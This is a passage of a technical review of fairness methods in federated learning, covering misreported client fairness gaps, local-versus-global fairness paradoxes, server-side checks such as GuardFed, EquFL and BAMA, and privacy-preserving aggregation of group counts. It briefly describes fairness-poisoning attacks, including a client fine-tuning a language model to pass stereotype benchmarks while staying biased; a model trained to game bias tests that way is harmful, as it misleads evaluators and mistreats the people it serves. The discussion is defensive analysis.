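Trivedi and colleagues assume that a malicious client can train its model however it likes but will report its gap honestly. They call this the method's most serious limitation. In the example with gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the biased client could report 0. This would raise its weight from 0.09 to 0.39, which is more than it would get if the server ignored fairness.

A digital signature would not prevent this. It shows that a report came from a particular bank and arrived unaltered, but the bank can still sign a false number. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation could help in principle, but the proof in *ZKP-FedEval* by Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025) shows only that a reported loss is below a threshold, not that the loss was calculated correctly. Even a complete proof would not show that the records were genuine. A bank could change the recorded group of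 some refused applicants until its gap disappeared, then calculate the gap correctly.

The problem of trusting what clients report predates fairness scores. FedAvg weights clients by the number of records they say they have, and *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes an attack in which clients exaggerate that number. Fairis avoids this attack by ignoring record counts, but Fairis-N reintroduces the vulnerability.

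A server can catch some false reports by comparing them with the clients' updates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests this for reported losses, with an aggregation rule that also uses the direction of each update. Of the 200 clients, 40% were malicious. They sent updates that pointed almost directly away from their true gradients, and reported losses equal to the honest average or up to one standard deviation below it. Their weights fell to zero in every case, and reporting a lower loss delayed this only from about round 22 to round 28.

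That attack was easy to spot in the updates. But in fairness poisoning, an attacker may send an update that differs from honest ones in only a few parameters, so the server might see nothing obvious in it that contradicts a false score.

Some methods don't require a separate report but still depend on a number that only the client knows. In q-FFL, which gives high-loss clients more influence, a client can multiply its update by its own loss before sending it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FUSE* that the server then cannot tell a client with twice the loss from an attacker that has doubled its update. In their solution, the server keeps a small set of labelled examples (20 per label in their tests) and uses it to estimate which mix of labels could have produced an update and what loss that mix implies. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 73.9% accuracy under the most damaging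 attack, compared with 43.8% for the next-best method.

Sun and colleagues study performance across clients, not across groups of people. Their theory also assumes that clients differ only in how common each label is. A bank whose loan officers held women to a higher standard would break that assumption, because "creditworthy" would mean something different in its records.

New methods still tend to rely on clients reporting honestly. In *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (El Bacha, Akram and colleagues, 2026), clients count their records by group and label and send the counts through secure aggregation. The server receives only the totals, which it uses to give rarer combinations more weight in training. The design assumes that all clients behave honestly. If the clients together had 1,000 records of women who repaid their loans and one client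 falsely reported another 1,000, the server would receive a total of 2,000 and give each real record of that kind half as much weight relative to other records.

### Two fair clients and an unfair whole

Even if every report is true and precise, the gaps may not show whether the model is fair overall. Here is how one global model might treat qualified applicants at two clients:

| | Qualified, group A | Approved | Qualified, group B | Approved | Equal opportunity gap |
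|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Client 2 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 0.98 |

The model approves every qualified person at client 1 and none at client 2. This could happen if, for example, it gave low scores to everyone from the area that client 2 serves. Within each client, qualified people in both groups are approved at the same rate, so each client truthfully reports a gap of 0. Across both clients, the model approves 99% of qualified people in group A but only 1% in group B, because 99% of those in group A are at client 1 and 99% of those in group B are at client 2.

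Fairis would give both clients a weight of one half, just as it would if the model really were fair everywhere. The reports are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on the reports alone can distinguish them.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, prove that for every kind of gap used here, all the local gaps can be zero while the overall gap is arbitrarily large. The overall gap can also be zero when the local gaps are large. If one client approves only qualified people from group A, another approves only qualified people from group B, and both groups are the same size at each client, then both local gaps are 1 and the overall gap is 0.

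Their example is a college with two departments. One admits 20% of women and 20% of men, and the other admits 80% of each. Of 100 women, 90 apply to the stricter department and 10 to the other, while 100 men apply in the reverse proportion. As a result, the college as a whole admits 26% of women and 74% of men.

People may disagree about whether the college is unfair, since each department treats women and men alike and applicants choose where to apply. The two clients are harder to defend, because everyone in that table qualifies and nearly everyone in group B is refused. A regulator who looked at either client alone would find no difference between the groups.

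The problem is small when clients serve similar mixes of the groups. Wang and colleagues show that the overall gap is at most the widest local gap plus a measure of how much the ratio of the groups varies between clients. If one client had 52 qualified people from group A and 48 from group B, and the other had 48 and 52, this measure would be about 0.08, so with local gaps of zero the overall gap could be at most about 0.08. For the clients in the table, the measure is 98. A gap can never exceed 1, so the limit is useless there.

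*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using a different measure of disparity, based on information theory. In one example, the local disparity is 0 and the global disparity is 0.53. The paper also proves that making every client fair does not guarantee global fairness, however good the method each client uses.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say it also applies to FairFed. It does apply to the version they tested, which estimates the overall gap by averaging the clients' gaps. The original FairFed adds up each client's contribution to the approval rates, so its server would correctly calculate a gap of 0.98. But both clients would be equally far from that gap, and FairFed changes weights only when the distances differ, so both would keep their weights even though the server had detected that the model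 was extremely unfair.

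## What can a server detect with test data of its own?

A server with its own labelled records, including each person's sex or race, can run each client's model on them and measure the gap between groups directly. It doesn't need clients to report fairness scores, so a client gains nothing by lying about its own. The server could also discover that two clients are each fair separately but unfair when taken together, if its records include people like those at both clients.

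To test each client's model, the server has to see the models separately, which secure aggregation prevents. It also needs enough test records, and they have to resemble the people the model will be used on. Suppose a model approves about three-quarters of qualified people, and the server has records for 100 qualified people from each of two groups. The standard error of the equal opportunity gap is then about 0.06, so the server could easily mistake a real gap of 0.10 for chance. With 1,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.02. Comparisons between clients are more precise because the server tests every client's model on the same people, so some of the chance variation cancels.

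### GuardFed

Li and colleagues designed GuardFed for servers that can collect only a little data. In their tests, the server had 1% of the original training records and generated synthetic records equal in number to another 4%.

1. The server converts each column of its real records to a bell curve and measures how the columns correlate. It draws new records with the same correlations and converts them back to the original scale.
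2. It trains a reference model on these records, giving each one the weight $\Pr(a)\Pr(y)/\Pr(a,y)$, where $a$ is the person's group and $y$ the label. In the invented lender's data, 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The weights are 0.83 and 1.25, so both groups of good borrowers count as 50.
3. In each round, the server measures the equal opportunity gap $F_k$ of client $k$'s model on its own records. It also measures how closely the client's update $u_k$ points in the same direction as $u_s$, the change that leads from the global model to the reference model.
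4. It combines the two measurements into a trust score and averages only the updates that score above a threshold, counting them equally.

The trust score is

$$\max\left(0,\cos(u_k,u_s)\right)\,e^{-\tau F_k}$$

where $\tau$ sets how heavily the gap counts. Take $\tau=5$ and a threshold of 0.2, both invented. A client with a cosine of 0.5 and a gap of 0.05 scores 0.39, and the server keeps its update. With a gap of 0.40 it would score 0.07, and the server would drop it. But the server would also drop an honest clinic with a gap of 0.05 if its unusual patients gave its update a cosine of only 0.2, since its score would be 0.16.

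The table shows equal opportunity gaps on COMPAS with and without the attack described earlier, in which a fifth of the clients swapped the racial groups in their data. Clients reweighted their records under every method. FLTrust also uses a reference model on the server, but it scores each update only on its direction, not its fairness.

| Method | Similar clients, no attack | Similar clients, attack | Different clients, no attack | Different clients, attack |
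|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.152 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.194 | 0.139 |
| FLTrust | 0.103 | 0.196 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| FairGuard | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.144 | 0.116 |
| GuardFed | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.004 |

GuardFed had the narrowest gap in every column, and its accuracy stayed between 65% and 66%, about the same as FedAvg's without an attack. Some of its advantage doesn't come from catching attackers, because its gap was also less than half of FedAvg's when every client was honest. In that case, it probably narrows the gap by leaving out honest clients whose models have wide gaps.

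GuardFed's gap was oddly narrower with the attack than without it. A filter that removed every attacker should leave the gap near 0.044, not 0.004. Perhaps some attackers got through and their swapped records cancelled part of the honest clients' bias, or perhaps the difference is noise. Li and colleagues do not report the spread between runs.

Another attack combined the swapped groups with updates meant to damage accuracy. When clients had similar data, this cut FairGuard's accuracy on COMPAS from 65% to about 55%, while GuardFed stayed above 65% with a gap below 0.05. GuardFed still worked when half of the clients were malicious, with its gap peaking at about 0.08 on the Adult income data and 0.05 on COMPAS. Most robust aggregation rules fail when half of the clients are malicious because they need an honest majority. *MUDGUARD* (2025) notes that FLTrust and a similar method, Zeno++, don't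 need one, but only where the server has a dataset for filtering updates.

### How few records are enough?

The usual versions of COMPAS cover roughly 6,000 to 7,000 people, so 1% is at most about 70 people. Fewer than half of them reoffended, so each racial group has perhaps 15 reoffenders. A gap measured on 15 people per group has a standard error of nearly 0.2, far larger than the gaps in the table.

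The synthetic records make the calculation smoother, but they add no new information about the population. If the 70 people include nobody from a small group, the synthetic records won't either. The method also preserves only how pairs of columns vary together, so a pattern across three columns, such as lower repayment only among self-employed women, may disappear.

Li and colleagues varied the size of the server's dataset on Adult from 1% of the full data, all of it real, to 10%. With attackers present, the gap fell from about 0.07 at 4% to about 0.01 at 10%. However, their main experiment in the same setting used 5% and had a gap of 0.015, so nearly all of the improvement would have come between 4% and 5%. Part of it seems more likely to be random variation. Without attackers, the gap fell only from about 0.04 to 0.025.

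Larger values of $\tau$ narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy, and at $\tau=50$ the model collapsed when attackers were present. At that setting, a gap of just 0.05 multiplies a client's score by 0.08, so the server may have had almost no updates left to average.

### When the server's records are skewed

GuardFed's real records came from the same training data as the clients' records, so they were representative by design. Li and colleagues did not test a skewed sample, which a real server could easily have.

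Suppose a client's model approves 80% of qualified men, 80% of qualified women with salaried jobs and 40% of qualified women who are self-employed. If one in ten of the qualified women in the server's records is self-employed, the model approves 76% of them and the server measures a gap of 0.04. If half of the qualified women who actually apply are self-employed, the model approves 60% of them and the real gap is 0.20. With $\tau=5$, the server would cut the client's score by 18%, although the real gap would justify a cut of 63%.

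The server can also make the opposite error and penalise a client that treats its own customers fairly. A bank with only salaried customers, for example, may have a model that is fair to them but does badly on the self-employed people in the server's records. Penalising the bank might still be right if other banks in the federation serve self-employed people, because every bank will receive the global model.

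A representative sample can hide unfairness too. Cerrato, Monreale and colleagues describe an "illusion of fairness", in which a global model looks fair on average when tested on the server but is unfair at individual clients. They consider two cases that most methods ignore. Clients may be biased on different attributes, one on sex and another on race, or they may favour different groups on the same attribute. Opposite gaps at two banks can cancel out in a test that mixes their customers. To detect these gaps, the server would have to know which records resemble which bank's customers.

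Server-held data may introduce bias. On Adult, with no attackers and similar clients, FedAvg had an equal opportunity gap of 0.018, while FLTrust had one of 0.274. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.1% and 82.4%. Class-Balanced FL, which also evaluates client models on server data, had a gap of 0.298. One possible cause is that a model trained on the server's few records relies too heavily on sex, and the server then favours clients whose updates resemble that model's. On COMPAS, however, FLTrust's gap was slightly narrower than FedAvg's. A server that uses its own data to protect accuracy should still check how this affects the fairness gap.

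### FairGuard and random records

FairGuard needs no real records. As Li and colleagues describe it, the server evaluates the clients' models on a randomly generated dataset and clusters the clients by the results. On COMPAS, FairGuard restored most of the fairness that the attack had removed. On Adult with similar clients, it reduced the fairness gap under attack to 0.091, compared with 0.216 for FedAvg, but that was still five times FedAvg's gap without an attack.

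The server can detect a model that uses sex directly by giving it many randomly generated applicants and comparing its decisions about the men and the women. But if the server draws each column independently, a model that discriminates by race through postcode will look fair, because race and postcode are unrelated in the generated data. Random records also have no meaningful true labels, so the server can compare approval rates but not error rates.

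A server that clusters clients also has to decide which cluster to trust. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a similar design to detect attacks on accuracy. The server measures each client model's loss on synthetic data, groups the clients by loss and aggregates only the updates from the largest group. A server that did the same with fairness gaps could strengthen a bias that most clients share, as robust aggregation can. GuardFed avoids this problem because it compares each client's fairness gap with zero, not with the majority's gap.

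### EquFL, a correction from the server

In EquFL, from Yu and colleagues, the server leaves the clients' updates unchanged and adds its own update to the average to narrow the global model's gap. The server doesn't need individual updates, but it does need test data, which it generates from the global models it already has.

During the first half of training, the server saves the global model after each round. It then starts with a set of made-up records and picks two saved models from different rounds. It trains the earlier model on these records, compares the result with the later model, and adjusts the records' features and labels to bring the two models closer. It repeats this with other pairs. The finished records (1,000 in the main tests) are meant to train a model in the same way as the clients' combined data.

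Comparing the two models' parameters requires the models to have the same structure, but Yu and colleagues say that the server uses a different network from the clients. They do not explain how the server makes the comparison.

In later rounds, the server changes the global model by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\gamma\,\nabla F_{\text{syn}}(w_t) + g_t\right)$$

where $g_t$ is the average of the clients' gradients, $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. $F_{\text{syn}}$ measures unfairness on the synthetic records. A fairness gap itself changes in jumps as people cross the approval threshold, so it has no useful gradient. For equalized odds, $F_{\text{syn}}$ instead adds up the differences in average loss between groups with the same true label.

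In the example of the three equal banks, the clients' average gradient pulls the weight on sex towards 0.3. If the correction pulls equally hard towards 0, the weight settles at 0.15. If the server's records are skewed so that 0.2 looks fairest, the weight settles at 0.25. This skewed correction would make a model whose weight was already at 0.1 more biased.

The table shows results for predicting income, with fairness measured by the equalized odds gap between the sexes. FedFB is an earlier method that builds fairness constraints into FedAvg. The two random corrections are controls that replace EquFL's update with random numbers.

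| Method | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.061 | 74.9% |
| Local reweighting | 0.048 | 73.9% |
| FedFB | 0.041 | 74.2% |
| Random correction, uniform | 0.045 | 72.2% |
| Random correction, normal | 0.066 | 70.1% |
| EquFL | 0.034 | 70.8% |

EquFL had the narrowest gap but lost four percentage points of accuracy. Its gap was less than 0.01 narrower than FedFB's, and it was 3.5 points less accurate. One of the random corrections narrowed the gap by more than half as much as EquFL did, so some of EquFL's improvement might come from disturbing the model rather than correcting its bias. But the other widened the gap, so disturbance alone does not reliably help.

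The improvement was smaller on the other two census tasks, where the gap by sex fell from 0.026 to 0.021 and from 0.056 to 0.047. For income by race, the gap fell from 0.340 to 0.298, or 12%. The paper's text reports improvements of 45% in equalized odds and 71.5% in demographic parity for the race task, but its table shows that these figures belong to the task by sex. The remaining two datasets contain images of digits and objects, and use odd and even class numbers in place of groups of people.

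Yu and colleagues prove that EquFL reaches the same optimum as FedAvg and conclude that it does not reduce accuracy. But a model at that optimum also has FedAvg's fairness gap. In the bank example, the weight on sex would return to 0.3. The proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as training continues. The experiments kept $\gamma$ at 1, so the proof does not cover them, which explains how accuracy could fall.

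A second theorem shows that each correction reduces unfairness compared with the same round without it, but only if the gradient of $F_{\text{syn}}$ is larger than its error, which is its distance from the gradient on the clients' real data. This condition becomes harder to meet as the model gets fairer, because the gradient shrinks while the error may not.

The quality of the synthetic records mattered a lot. When the server built them from 30 randomly chosen rounds instead of the first 30, the gap was 0.057, hardly better than FedAvg's 0.061. More records helped up to about 1,000, but made little difference after that. The choice of measure also matters. When Yu and colleagues aimed the correction at consistency (similar predictions for similar people), the equalized odds gap rose to 0.101.

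EquFL identifies groups from the features in the synthetic records, so it works only if the sensitive attribute is one of the model's inputs. If a lender leaves race out of its model, the server can't reconstruct a race column from the saved global models. The synthetic labels also imitate the clients' labels, including any past discrimination in them, and a correction for equalized odds would leave that discrimination in place.

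### BAMA and stereotype tests for language models

A server that fine-tunes a language model can use public tests instead of customer records. Zhao and colleagues, whose experiments mixed clients with stereotyped and ordinary text, propose a method called Bias-Aware Model Aggregation, or BAMA. In each round, the server runs every client's model on a quarter of CrowS-Pairs and on the validation set of StereoSet. If the scores are $C_k$ and $S_k$, with 50 meaning no preference for stereotypes, the client's bias score and weight are

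$$b_k = \alpha\left(|C_k-50|+|S_k-50|\right), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{e^{-\lambda b_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda b_j}}$$

where $\alpha$ scales the score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the server penalises bias. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3 without a federation, the two deviations added up to 40.9 on biased data and 30.6 on clean data. If one client had the first score and two had the second, then $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$ would give the biased client a weight of 0.15 and the others 0.42 each.

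The table shows deviations from 50 under FedAvg, with CrowS-Pairs first and StereoSet second.

| Model | One biased client of three | The same with BAMA | Three clean clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 21.06 / 19.14 | 20.01 / 17.96 | 18.24 / 17.62 |
| Mistral | 19.79 / 17.34 | 18.72 / 16.18 | 17.75 / 14.98 |
| Phi 3 | 18.82 / 13.68 | 16.32 / 12.05 | 16.67 / 12.43 |
| Gemma 2 | 17.52 / 20.23 | 15.14 / 18.82 | 14.35 / 16.98 |

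BAMA lowered the bias score by about 1.5 points on average across four models, three algorithms and two tests, with a reduction in all 24 comparisons. On LLaMA 3 with FedAvg, adding one biased client raised the bias score, and BAMA removed just over a third of that increase on CrowS-Pairs and about three-quarters on StereoSet. The model was still slightly more biased than before any fine-tuning.

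Zhao and colleagues use the same benchmarks to set the weights and to grade the result, and they do not describe a separate set of questions for the final test. If that test includes questions the server used to choose weights, the improvement will look larger than it would on new questions. This might help explain why Phi 3 scored better with a biased client and BAMA than with three clean clients. Chance could also produce that result, because a quarter of CrowS-Pairs is about 375 sentence pairs, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.4 points.

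The printed formula for FedAvg is another reason for doubt, because it multiplies each client's update by both its bias weight, $\omega_k$, and its share of the data, $n_k/n$. With three clients of equal size, the bias weights add up to one and each share is a third, so the combined weights add up to a third. The global model would then move a third as far in each round as under ordinary FedAvg, and this alone could keep LLaMA 3 closer to its original, less biased state.

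The code may rescale the weights so that they add up to one, in which case the problem is only in the written formula and not in the experiments. Short steps also can't explain the results with FedAdam, where BAMA lowered the scores by averages of 1.3 and 1.6 points, because the FedAdam formula uses only the bias weights, which do add up to one. Anyone relying on the FedAvg results should check the code for rescaling, or compare BAMA with plain FedAvg that takes equally short steps.

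BAMA's version for FedProx has a different weakness. It multiplies FedProx's penalty on local movement by the client's weight, so a more biased client, which gets a lower weight, also gets a weaker penalty. Its model can then move further during local training, and the lower weight at aggregation has to offset a larger update.

Public tests give the server data to use, but clients can get them too. A malicious client could train its model to answer CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet without stereotypes while leaving the rest of its behaviour biased. Even without such manipulation, the scores may be a poor guide to how the model treats people. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that most evaluations of methods for reducing bias compare the probabilities a model assigns to biased and unbiased text, which can differ from how it behaves in real use. Both of BAMA's tests work this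 way. A model could stop preferring stereotyped sentences and still give women worse advice about a loan.

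## Can the whole model's bias be measured and reduced without exposing any client?

The two clients that each reported a gap of 0 while their combined gap was 0.98 had sent the server rates, which can't be added across clients the way counts can. Suppose each client tests the global model on its own records and sends four counts: the qualified people in group A, those among them the model approved, and the same two numbers for group B. Client 1 sends (99, 99, 1, 1) and client 2 sends (1, 0, 99, 0). The sum is (100, 99, 100, 1), so the model approves 99% of the qualified people in group A and 1% of those in group B.

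The masking protocol that hides updates can also hide these counts, because the server needs only the sum. The server can then compute the exact equal opportunity gap across all the clients' records without any test data of its own, but the sum does not show which client caused the gap.

The totals can still expose a client. With only two clients, either one can subtract its own counts from a published total to get the other's. Comparing totals across rounds also reveals more about counts than about updates, because the counts of training records stay the same from round to round. If one of ten hospitals skips a week, subtracting that week's total from the previous week's gives its counts exactly. A consortium can avoid this problem by counting once, with every client present, or by adding noise.

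### Group weights

The simplest use of the totals is to reweight the training records. The weights need totals from the whole federation, as the college with two departments shows. Neither department would find anything to correct in its own records, but across the college 26 of 100 women and 74 of 100 men were admitted. Weights based on the totals are 1.92 for each admitted woman and 0.68 for each admitted man, so the admitted women and the admitted men each count as 50 applicants.

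Abay and colleagues proposed global reweighing in 2020. Each client adds noise to its counts before sending them to the server, so the server still receives approximate figures for every client. The weights calculated from these counts also go out of date if clients join or leave during training.

*PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) presents a version for phones, where each client is one person and so can't compare groups by itself. Each phone splits its label counts and its owner's group into random shares and sends them to several servers. With three servers, for example, a phone picks three random numbers that add up to the true one and gives each server a different pair. One server's pair reveals nothing about the true number, but any two servers could combine their pairs to recover it. The servers jointly calculate the totals, add noise and publish the weights.

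PrivFairFL can also correct a finished model. Each phone sends the servers secret shares of its owner's group, the true labels and the model's predicted probabilities. The servers work out each group's error rates at 1,001 possible approval thresholds, and one server picks a threshold for each group. Pentyala and colleagues found that reweighting helped more on a very unbalanced advertising dataset, while adjusting thresholds helped more on a nearly balanced set of film ratings.

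SaFer-FL, a method from El Bacha and colleagues, sends group counts through ordinary secure aggregation, so it does not need several independent servers. The table shows accuracy and the equal opportunity gap between the sexes. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy noise.

| Method | Film ratings, accuracy | Film ratings, gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.4% | 0.091 | 70.8% | 0.121 |
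| PrivFairFL reweighting | 58.5% | 0.042 | not tested | not tested |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 62.0% | 0.0003 | 70.4% | 0.025 |
| SaFer-FL, $\varepsilon=10$ | 61.2% | 0.020 | 69.4% | 0.035 |
| SaFer-FL, $\varepsilon=5$ | 59.8% | 0.036 | 68.8% | 0.029 |
| SaFer-FL, $\varepsilon=1$ | 58.8% | 0.001 | 68.0% | 0.070 |

Without noise, SaFer-FL removed most of the gap on both datasets and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The noisy results on film ratings are harder to interpret. About 58% of the ratings were positive, so a model that always predicted "positive" would have a gap of zero and be about as accurate as PrivFairFL or SaFer-FL at $\varepsilon=1$. The test also had only 75 users, about 24 of them women.

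El Bacha and colleagues credit part of the improvement over PrivFairFL to a new scaling factor in the weights. But the factor is common to all the weights, and the training loss divides by their sum, so the factor cancels out and can't have made a difference. On film ratings, where each user belongs to one group, the division also cancels any extra weight for women as a whole. The weights still balance positive and negative ratings within each sex, which was apparently enough.

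### Penalties that respond to the gap

Reweighting adjusts the data once and hopes that the gap closes. The server can instead measure the gap every round and push until it is small enough. The aim is

$$\min_w \sum_k p_k F_k(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\Delta(w)| \le \xi$$

where $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of the records, $F_k$ is its average loss, $\Delta$ is the gap across all clients (with a sign) and $\xi$ is the largest gap allowed. The usual way to solve this is to turn the limit into two penalties, one for each direction of bias:

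$$\sum_k p_k F_k(w) + \lambda_+\left(\Delta(w)-\xi\right) + \lambda_-\left(-\Delta(w)-\xi\right)$$

The multipliers $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are never negative. The server raises each one while the gap exceeds the limit in its direction and lowers it once the gap is back within the limit.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FedFACT*, use this approach. Leaving out some details, one round goes as follows.

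1. The server sends out the global model and the multipliers.
2. Each client runs the model on its own records and calculates its contribution to the overall gap.
3. The client turns the multipliers into training costs. If the model approves too few people in group B, wrongly refusing someone in group B now costs more. It then trains as usual.
4. The client sends its update and its contribution.
5. The server averages the updates, adds up the contributions to get $\Delta$, and sets $\lambda_+ \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda_+ + \eta(\Delta-\xi))$, with the matching step for $\lambda_-$. Here $\eta$ is a step size.

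For equal opportunity, a client's contribution is the number of qualified people it approves in group A divided by the number of qualified people in group A across all clients, minus the same fraction for group B. In the two-client example, client 1 contributes 99/100 − 1/100 = 0.98 and client 2 contributes 0. The contributions add up to the whole model's gap, but they don't show which client is at fault. Client 1's contribution equals the whole gap because it approves everyone, and nearly everyone it serves is in group A.

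The example of the three equal banks shows how the penalty affects honest clients. Suppose the gap equals the weight on sex, each bank's loss has a curvature of 1, and the limit is 0.05. A multiplier of $\lambda$ lowers every bank's optimum by $\lambda$, so the average settles at $0.3-\lambda$ and the server stops raising $\lambda$ at 0.25. If each bank trained its model to completion, the two honest banks would end up at −0.25, with models that favour women, and the biased bank at 0.65. The average would be 0.05, so the server can bring the global model within the limit without knowing which bank's records caused the gap, but the penalty shifts all three banks by the same amount.

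FedFACT also lets each client limit the gap among its own customers. The multipliers for that limit never leave the client, and the client combines the global model with a second model of its own. The table shows demographic parity gaps with both limits applied. "After training" is a variant that adjusts the model's decisions without changing the model.

| Method | Adult, accuracy | Overall gap | Widest client gap | COMPAS, accuracy | Overall gap | Widest client gap |
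|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5% | 0.177 | 0.231 | 69.7% | 0.277 | 0.359 |
| FairFed | 80.7% | 0.098 | 0.143 | 59.4% | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| FedFACT, during training | 82.0% | 0.001 | 0.040 | 61.2% | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| FedFACT, after training | 82.7% | 0.013 | 0.027 | 67.3% | 0.014 | 0.064 |

These reductions are large, and accuracy on Adult fell by only about two percentage points. On COMPAS, it fell by more than eight with the version that acts during training. The other version did much better on COMPAS, but it has to know each person's group when it makes a decision, and it can give two people with the same score different answers because of their groups. A lender may not be allowed to use group membership this way.

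The tests used only two clients for COMPAS and five for Adult. The paper gives the limit $\xi$ as 0.01, but elsewhere it reports the same figures for training-time FedFACT with a limit of zero. In the printed algorithm, each client subtracts $\xi$ before the server adds up the contributions, so the limit with five clients would be $5\xi$. Subtracting $\xi$ only once would correct this.

An older method, FPFL, combined multipliers with privacy noise. According to *PUFFLE* (2024), it allowed clients only one local step per round, which made training slow and required a lot of communication. Inria's *Enable Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* adds several group-fairness algorithms to the declearn software library, with support for secure aggregation, so operators don't have to build all of this themselves.

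### Helping whoever does worst

Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains for the worst possible mixture of the clients' data rather than trying to close a gap. In practice, this means giving more weight to whichever client has the highest loss. For the three banks, this would make the model more biased, because the weight on sex that minimises the highest loss is 0.45, halfway between 0 and 0.9, compared with 0.3 under FedAvg.

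*Federating for Learning Group Fair Models* (2021) applies the same minimax idea to groups of people. If $L_a(w)$ is the average loss for group $a$ across all clients, the aim is

$$\min_w \max_a L_a(w)$$

Bounded group loss is a milder version that minimises the overall loss but requires $L_a(w)\le B$ for every group, where $B$ is a limit someone has to choose.

Suppose one model has losses of 0.10 and 0.30 for two groups of equal size, and another has 0.28 and 0.29. Minimax training selects the second, which nearly triples one group's loss to make the other's slightly lower. Under bounded group loss with $B=0.30$, both models are acceptable and the choice is the first, because its average loss is lower. Whether either choice is fair depends on what the losses represent. Two groups can also have equal losses but a wide equal opportunity gap, for example if the model wrongly refuses people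 in one group and wrongly approves people in the other.

In principle, clients can easily protect group losses by sending each group's total loss and number of records through secure aggregation, but many methods don't include this protection. Pentyala and colleagues criticise several 2021 methods for sending the server unprotected parameters or fairness figures, and *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) also warns that fairness methods can require clients to share more than their updates.

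### FairTrade

*FairTrade* (Badar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) has the server find the strength of the fairness penalty by trial. Each client minimises its usual loss plus $\zeta$ times the penalty. The server tries different values of $\zeta$ and the learning rate, collects the resulting accuracy and fairness from the clients, and uses a statistical model of these results to choose what to try next. This adds several exchanges between the server and the clients to every round.

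FairTrade measures balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each label. If 80% of people have a positive label, a model that predicts a positive label for everyone is 80% accurate and has no demographic parity gap, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. More papers on fairness should report this figure. Badar and colleagues found that some earlier federated methods fell as low as 50%, so their narrow gaps are meaningless. They report that FairTrade had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness when compared with six other methods on five datasets, and that it also performed well under deliberate fairness poisoning.

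However, the server does not measure the gap it is supposed to reduce. Badar and colleagues correctly define the overall gap on everyone's records together, but then calculate it as a weighted average of the clients' gaps, which is 0 for the two clients above. Having clients send counts instead would fix this with almost no overhead. They also claim that secure aggregation guarantees "zero privacy leakage", which is too strong, because the totals and the model still reveal some information.

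### Encrypting the scores

Secure aggregation is hard to combine with methods such as FairFed that give clients different weights. If two clients add masks of +7 and −7 to their updates and the server then weights the updates by 0.5 and 0.25, the masks don't cancel and 1.75 is left over. FairFed therefore has clients apply their own weights to their updates before masking them.

*Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues, 2025) instead uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the server do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Clients encrypt their updates and their fairness gaps. The server calculates the weights and the weighted sum of the updates in encrypted form, then sends back the result. A minimum number of clients must cooperate to decrypt it.

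Fairness gaps are worth hiding because they can help an attacker with membership inference, which means working out whether someone's record was in the training data. The attacker usually trains imitation models and studies how they behave, and knowing the real model's gap gives the attacker a target for the imitations to match. On the Adult dataset, the attack's accuracy rose from 50% to 63% as the imitations' equal opportunity gap came closer to the real model's.

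The encryption added about 5% to the running time on Adult and COMPAS and 2% on a set of face photographs, where training took longer. Communication is a bigger burden. By the paper's formula, ten clients that decrypt a model with two million parameters exchange about 2.7 GB in total per round, which hospitals could manage but phones could not.

Encryption also required a change to FairFed, because exponentials and absolute values take a lot of computation on encrypted numbers. The server instead multiplies a client's usual weight by $1-\beta(F_k-F)^2$, where $F_k$ is the client's gap and $F$ is the overall gap. With $\beta=1$, a client whose gap differs from the overall gap by 0.25 loses 6% of its weight before rescaling, compared with 22% under the original exponential formula. Bendoukha and colleagues found that this change had only a limited effect on fairness.

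Another drawback, which the paper does not dwell on, is that the server never sees the global model. Even a server with excellent test data therefore can't check the model, so the clients have to check it themselves or give it to someone who will.

### What each method reveals

| Method | What a client sends besides its update | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Global reweighing | Noisy counts by group and label | Each client's noisy counts |
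| SaFer-FL | Masked counts by group and label | Exact totals |
| PrivFairFL, reweighting | Shares of its group and label counts | Weights based on noisy totals |
| PrivFairFL, thresholds | Shares of its group, labels and predictions | Noisy error rates for each group |
| FedFACT | Its contribution to the overall gap, every round | Each contribution, or only the sum with secure aggregation |
| FairTrade | Its own gap and balanced accuracy | Weighted averages |
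| Encrypted FairFed | Its encrypted gap | No client's gap and no readable model |

### Noise and small groups

Exact totals can reveal a lot about a small group, and the standard remedy is to add noise. If noise adds 10 to the number of approved people, the approval rate shifts by 50 percentage points in a group of 20, but by half a point in a group of 2,000. PrivFairFL adds noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ to each count, so an error of 10 is typical at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Even at $\varepsilon=1$, where the typical error is one person, the rate for a group of 20 shifts by five points.

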